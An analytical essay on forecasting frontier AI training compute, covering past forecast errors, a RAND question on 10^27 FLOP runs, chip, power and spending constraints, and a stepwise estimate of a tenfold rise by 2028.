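The evidence is mixed. The five compute forecasts come from only three periods (2019, 2021 and 2022), and the errors were in the direction expected from the habit in 2019 and 2022 but not in 2021. If the direction were as random as a coin toss, at least two of the three periods would match half the time.

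Uneven growth in the record may better explain why the errors changed sign. Forecasts based on average growth since 2012 err in the same direction as the forecasters in all five rows, too high for every date before GPT-4's release and too low for every date after it. Anyone who assumed a steady rate of 4x or 5x a year would have looked too high until February 2023 and too low by the end of that year, without any change in method.

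The average since 2012 still did much better overall, with a typical miss (the geometric mean over the five rows) of a factor of 2.9, compared with 6.5 for the three-year rule and 6.9 for the forecasters. This favors using a long record even when a recent slowdown looks real, but the evidence is weak because the rows share outcomes and the rules benefit from later corrections. Without the 2019 forecast, which started from the wrong AlphaStar figure, the forecasters' typical miss falls to 4.1, about the same as the scatter of year-end records around their fitted line. Forecasters should probably allow a factor of about 4 either way, even when looking only one to three years ahead.

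Forecasters in the 2022 tournament generally underestimated AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scored 38 resolved questions. On four measures of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and domain experts had given them 24.6 percent. The least expected result was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent probability.

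That could explain the low spending forecasts without appealing to base rates. It cannot explain the 2021 tournament, in which Metaculus forecasters guessed too low on benchmarks and too high on compute. The 2022 participants were also not pessimistic about technology in general, since they overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found that individual participants did no better than simple trend extrapolation. The group's median was more accurate than individual participants but did not clearly beat extrapolation either. Many of the 38 questions were about quantities that change slowly, which suit extrapolation.

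**The boom after ChatGPT.** OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a month after the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament closed, and investment in AI rose sharply over the following years. A forecaster counting past windows in October 2022 would have found no precedent for that boom in the history of training compute. The boom doesn't explain GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained before it released ChatGPT, but it probably helps explain why the record for training compute rose another 24-fold by mid-2025.

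These explanations are hard to separate because each would have produced low forecasts in late 2022. The next test may come from the older Metaculus group, which has two dates still to resolve. Forecasting closed in March 2025 with medians of 5.2 × 10^26 and 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP. The smaller figure is almost exactly Grok 4's compute. If the larger one refers to the end of 2030, when the group is due to resolve, it implies growth of only about 1.6x a year after Grok 3. Old forecasts may be pulling that median down, but the implied growth is well below every base rate for the record since 2012.

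### The open question at 10^27 FLOP

In September 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters whether anyone would train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before 1 June 2027. By mid-December 2025, the consensus in its *Forecasted Questions* was an 81 percent chance that a US developer would do so and a 55 percent chance that a developer elsewhere would.

Grok 4 held the record at 5 × 10^26 when the question opened, so a US developer needed to double it in about 20 months. RAND's introduction for forecasters mentioned two published trends, one with compute doubling every 3.4 months and the other every 6 months. On either trend, the record would have passed 10^27 by January 2026. The introduction also warned that companies were increasingly running into limits on energy, hardware and money.

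The consensus forecast of 81 percent was close to the base rate. The training compute record at least doubled in 85 percent of two-year windows since 2012 and in 64 to 71 percent of one-year windows, so the rate for a 20-month period should fall between the two.

The 55 percent for other countries is harder to justify by counting. Apart from Google's London-based subsidiary DeepMind, the last developer outside the United States to set the overall record was Baidu in December 2021. RAND excludes any model with a US organisation behind it. A proper base rate would need a separate list of the largest non-US runs and an estimate of how far below 10^27 they were.

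By the end of 2026, estimates for two US models were close to the threshold, at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Claude Mythos 5 and nearly 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra. RAND decides whether they count using the rules in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), which put a developer's own statement first. Without one, RAND uses Epoch AI's estimate, regardless of its confidence label, and consults experts only if Epoch AI has stopped producing estimates. A forum estimate or a newspaper report is not enough by itself.

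Suppose a model really used 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and Epoch AI publishes an estimate with a log-normal error. If the estimate is good enough for the "Confident" label, it has a 65 percent chance of being at least 10^27 FLOP. The chance is 57 percent for a "Likely" estimate and 55 percent for a "Speculative" one.

When several models are near the threshold, estimation errors make a yes more likely, because one high estimate is enough. For example, if three models each used 7 × 10^26 FLOP, each would have a 40 percent chance of appearing to reach the 10^27 threshold with a "Likely" estimate. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one appearing to reach it would be 78 percent. Epoch AI's errors for different models are probably related, since it uses similar methods and assumptions, so the true figure would be lower but still above 40 percent.

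Estimation error could also void the question, because RAND will cancel it if new information shows that a model published before it opened had already used 10^27 FLOP. For Grok 4 to meet that condition, Epoch AI would have to double its estimate of the model's training compute, a smaller change than in 2025, when it more than tripled its estimate for GPT-4.5.

Something similar has already happened to a question about a lower threshold. A Metaculus (2024) question depended on the US government identifying a model above 10^26 FLOP. The community gave it a 90 percent chance, but Metaculus annulled it on 20 January 2025, the day the Trump administration took office. Grok 3 passed 10^26 FLOP a month later, by Epoch AI's estimate, so the forecasters were right about compute, but the annulment left their forecast without a result.

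For the RAND question, a forecaster at the end of 2026 therefore needs to estimate the probability that a US developer has trained or will train such a model in time, and the probability that, if so, a developer or Epoch AI will publish a figure of at least 10^27 for it. If these are 95 and 80 percent, for example, the chance of a yes is 76 percent. The second probability should probably be lower than the first, because Epoch AI has not published an estimate above Grok 4's in 17 months.

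## Checking the base rate against chips, power and money

A base rate is a good guide to the next two years only if the forces driving growth are similar to those in the reference class. Evidence about chips, power and money can be used alongside the base rate to help a forecaster judge whether 2027 and 2028 will look more like the slow years after AlphaGo Zero or the fast ones since GPT-4.

### Where the growth came from

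Epoch AI attributes the 5x yearly growth in the training compute of frontier language models to more chips, faster chips and longer runs. It estimates that run length has grown 1.4x a year since 2020 (90 percent interval 1.3x to 1.5x). *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post, covers the number and speed of chips by listing the hardware behind successive generations of models.

| Year | Training system | Chips | Operations per second per chip | Total per second |
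|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-4 | 24,000 A100s | 0.3 × 10^15 | 7.2 × 10^18 |
| 2024 | Grok 3, GPT-4.5 | 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10^15 | 1 × 10^20 |
| 2026 | OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwells | 2.5 × 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^21 |

Over four years, the number of chips grew about 2.1x a year and the speed of each chip 1.7x a year. Multiplying these by the 1.4x a year from longer runs gives 5x a year, which matches Epoch AI's trend.

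Chip speed can probably keep growing for a few years, since Nvidia's next generation is already on its way. The number of chips depends mainly on money. Run length is limited because a company that starts a long run commits itself to today's algorithms and chips while both are improving.

A company that wants the best possible model by a fixed date can start training later to use better algorithms and chips, but that leaves fewer months to train. If those improvements multiply the value of each month of computing by g every year, the best run length is 1/ln(g) years. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware 1.35x, so g is about 4.05 and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. This is also Epoch AI's median, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the 1.4x trend, runs would reach this limit in May 2027, though the date could be anywhere from August 2025 to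 September 2029.

The largest runs may have more room to lengthen than that suggests. According to Infobae, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra for 90 to 120 days, about as long as people think GPT-4 took. A nine-month run would give the next record a one-time gain of about 2.5x. If runs stop getting longer, growth falls from 5x a year to about 3.6x, and expected growth over two years falls from 25x to 13x, which is still more than tenfold but far below 32x.

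### Training runs are outgrowing chip sales

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Training compute for frontier language models has been growing twice as fast, and it cannot outgrow chip sales forever.

Longer runs account for part of the difference. If each year chips grow 2.5x and runs lengthen 1.4x, training compute can grow 3.5x a year without any run taking a larger share of the world's chips. Growth of 5x requires that share to rise by about 1.4x a year. The share is still small. Astra's 100,000 GPUs, if they were Blackwells, equal about 250,000 H100s, a little over 1 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

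A company can also take a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates all the compute each of five developers was using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The last column divides those estimates by the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably in operation, assuming chips take three months to install.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of world total |
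|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.1 million | | 38% |

OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that if two leading companies together start with 20 percent of the total and grow 4x a year while the total grows 3x, they would double their share in about two and a half years and hold around 80 percent within five.

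The same arithmetic for all five developers gives less time, because they start with more.

| Growth of the five | Growth of the world total | Their share doubles in | They would use every chip by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 3x a year | 2.4 years | Spring 2029 |
| 4x a year | 2.5x a year | 1.5 years | Early 2028 |
| 5x a year | 2.5x a year | 1 year | Spring 2027 |

If anything, these dates are too late, because other businesses will not give up all their chips. Meta, for example, uses much of its supply for recommendation systems. On the other hand, a single run can grow faster than a company's stock of chips by using a larger share of it. Astra used the equivalent of about 14 percent of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Half of OpenAI's chips at that date, running for 100 days at 40 percent utilisation, would deliver about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, three times Astra's total. OpenAI would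 have to give up most of its experiments to do this, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than to a likely run size.

Once the leading companies have used up this headroom, they can grow only as fast as the industry. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output, and already took up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits. Epoch AI calculates that growth of 4x a year from that point would require spending to more than double annually, even with better chips. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

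### Forecasts built from supply

In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing about 4x a year until 2030, and estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site (1 to 5 GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites (2 to 45 GW) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
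| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays in passing signals between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, limited first by power and then by chips. It based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,000 H100s and 27 megawatts. The larger run would need 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4x more efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to save another 2x, and training to last three times as long, which together would cut the power needed by a factor of 24. That leaves about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 GW.

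That study estimated what would be feasible if companies paid for it, so its estimate is an upper limit on what to expect. Growing from Astra's roughly 10^27 FLOP to 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030 requires a 3.8x increase each year, or 14x every two years. A tenfold rise by the end of 2028 is therefore only a little below the limit.

Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. A company that wants to train a model at a new site and release it by the end of 2028 should therefore have started building by about mid-2026, so most candidate sites should already be visible. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. At 40 percent utilisation for 100 days, Hyperion could deliver about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, 13 times Astra's compute. Neither company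 has said it will use a whole site for one run.

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, included a supply forecast that people can now check. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25x a year until the end of 2027, as chips improved 1.35x a year and their number grew 1.65x a year. The leading company's share would rise 1.5x a year, so its compute would grow 3.4x a year.

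| Measure | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimate in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold |
| Growth of the world total in 2025 | 2.1x | About 3x |
| OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 | About 1.6 million | 1.74 million |
| Spending on AI data centers in 2026 | $600 billion | Approaching $1 trillion a year |

The OpenAI figure applies Dean's 3.4x growth to his estimate of 460,000 H100s at the end of 2024. The two spending figures may not cover exactly the same things. Still, in its first year the forecast was close on levels and somewhat low on growth, a better record than most of the forecasts of training compute. Dean expected the number of chips to grow only about 1.25x a year after 2027, because AI would be competing for a large part of the capacity of the most advanced chip factories.

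### A slowdown after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028* reaches a similar conclusion from spending. The 100,000-chip systems of 2024 cost $4 billion to $5 billion, and the Abilene site will cost $22 billion to $28 billion, growth of about 2.35x a year. At that rate, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which the paper calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which it argues nobody will pay unless AI has become far more capable. If budgets then stop growing, computing power would grow only as fast as computing gets cheaper, about 1.4x a year. The computing power of the largest training systems would have grown 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and would take another 22 years to do so again.

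In the comments, Dean proposed a milder 1.56x a year, from 1.3x more chips and 1.2x better ones. He thought chip companies' profit margins would collapse when demand stopped growing, so each dollar would buy more compute. The reply was that margins make up at most 60 percent of the cost of a training system, so removing them entirely would save less than three of the 22 years. Both sides expected growth to fall by more than half from its current pace.

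*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) converted OpenAI's projected spending into compute and also found a slowdown, with growth following the old trend only until about 2028. In the paper's model, this causes a delay from 2029 to 2033 in when AI agents can complete month-long software tasks half the time. The model assumes that compute limits research progress, so AI researchers could not speed it up on their own.

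These arguments matter less for a forecast ending in December 2028 than for one ending in 2030. Most of the next two years fall before the expected slowdown, so the years since 2020 still look like a reasonable reference class. Using the same windows to forecast 2029 and 2030 would treat the years before and after the expected slowdown as alike.

### The next very large runs

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has described OpenAI's next training stage as a run on 400,000 GPUs, compared with about 100,000 for Astra, but gave no starting date. Infobae estimates that the chips would draw about 1.2 GW if they were current Blackwell systems, and could fill the whole Abilene complex.

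With the same chips and the same length of run, four times as many GPUs would give four times Astra's compute, or about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That would be 8 times Grok 4's figure and 3 times the estimate for Claude Mythos 5, short of a tenfold jump from either. A nine-month run would raise the total to about 10^28 FLOP, as would Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which Dean expected to be 2.4 times as fast. The announced cluster therefore makes a large step likely, but a tenfold rise over today's record would need a longer run, faster chips or a second step within the two years.

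Both leading companies have also slowed down on purpose. In August 2026 OpenAI put its largest planned frontier run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*). Anthropic delayed the start of its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can verify either date.

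The delayed run may not be enormous. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, guessed that the delayed run would use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, down from an earlier guess of 6 × 10^27. He thought the largest Claude models had probably used more than 10^26, but his calculations allow 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5, which is less than Grok 4 used. The estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 for Mythos 5 now looks less reliable, and Astra's figure of nearly 10^27 is the better guess for the true record.

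### Better models without larger runs

Recent data from OpenAI suggest that a model's quality is an unreliable way to detect a much larger training run. *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text before any post-training. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76.

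METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of 13 of these models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It found that loss had fallen by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

Raw compute can explain only a small part of Astra's improvement over GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's compute, and its loss of 0.876 was roughly 0.034 lower. Astra used about five times GPT-4.5's compute, which would lower loss by another 0.024 if each tenfold increase in compute had the same effect. Loss actually fell by 0.116, to 0.76. The 0.024 estimate is crude, partly because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, but the gap is large enough that even a sizable error wouldn't close it. Most of the improvement must have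 come from better algorithms and data.

OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation. A forum user, gw (2026), suggests instead in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and spare computing power at once. If so, the fast decline is a one-time catch-up. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes how little loss changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement.

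Loss is also an imperfect guide to ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The figures in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* show how much that matters. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, at 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on a combined index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored 137, below o3. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR noted in December that general indexes of ability had not broken their trend when loss did.

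Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded that much of the recent gain in ability came from algorithms and that compute is a poorer indicator of ability than outsiders expected, which matters for regulators (IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*). Better algorithms could either slow or speed up growth in the compute record. They let a company reach a given ability with a smaller run, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, but they also make a very large run more valuable.

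### From a base rate to a probability

The four-step forecast below addresses whether the largest publicly known training run will grow at least tenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. The low column shifts every input toward a lower result, and the high column toward a higher one.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Base rate from past two-year windows | 50% | 63% | 71% |
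| 2. Move halfway towards the estimate from supply | 45% | 60% | 71% |
| 3. Allow for companies holding back | 34% | 52% | 68% |
| 4. Allow for runs that nobody can estimate | 24% | 44% | 65% |

The starting point of 63 percent is the weighted average of the rates counted from 2012, 2017 and 2020. It is uncertain because those counts use at most seven separate windows.

The second step uses growth of 3.6x a year, the long-term trend excluding the effect of longer training runs. Combined with the past spread of yearly growth, this gives a 56 percent chance of a tenfold rise in two years. The chance would be 71 percent at 5x a year and 39 percent at 2.5x, the growth rate of chip sales. Moving halfway between the two figures, under Kahneman and Tversky's rule, is a judgment call, but they are so close that the weight hardly matters in the central case.

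The third step is the least certain. Past windows include years when companies found smaller runs more attractive, but none in which they postponed large runs for safety. At 3.6x a year, a six-week delay reduces growth by a factor of 1.16 and the probability of a tenfold rise by only about 3 points. A long hold or an agreed limit on new models would reduce both much more. The central case assumes a 15 percent chance that such a hold or limit restrains every leading company through 2028, and a 10 percent chance of a tenfold rise even if it does. The chance of restraint is 30 percent in the low case and 5 percent in the high case. None of these percentages is based on data.

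The last step multiplies the estimate by the chance that a developer or research group publishes a credible figure for the run. The central case uses 85 percent, with a range of 70 to 95 percent. Past windows also counted only public estimates, so the base rate already reflects some nondisclosure. The discount covers the decline in disclosure since Grok 4.

The forecast of about 44 percent also depends on which run the forecaster starts from. If Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP is still the published record at the end of 2026, but Astra actually used 10^27, then a run only five times larger than Astra's would be ten times the published record. The supply estimate then rises from 56 to 71 percent and the final forecast from 44 to 50 percent.
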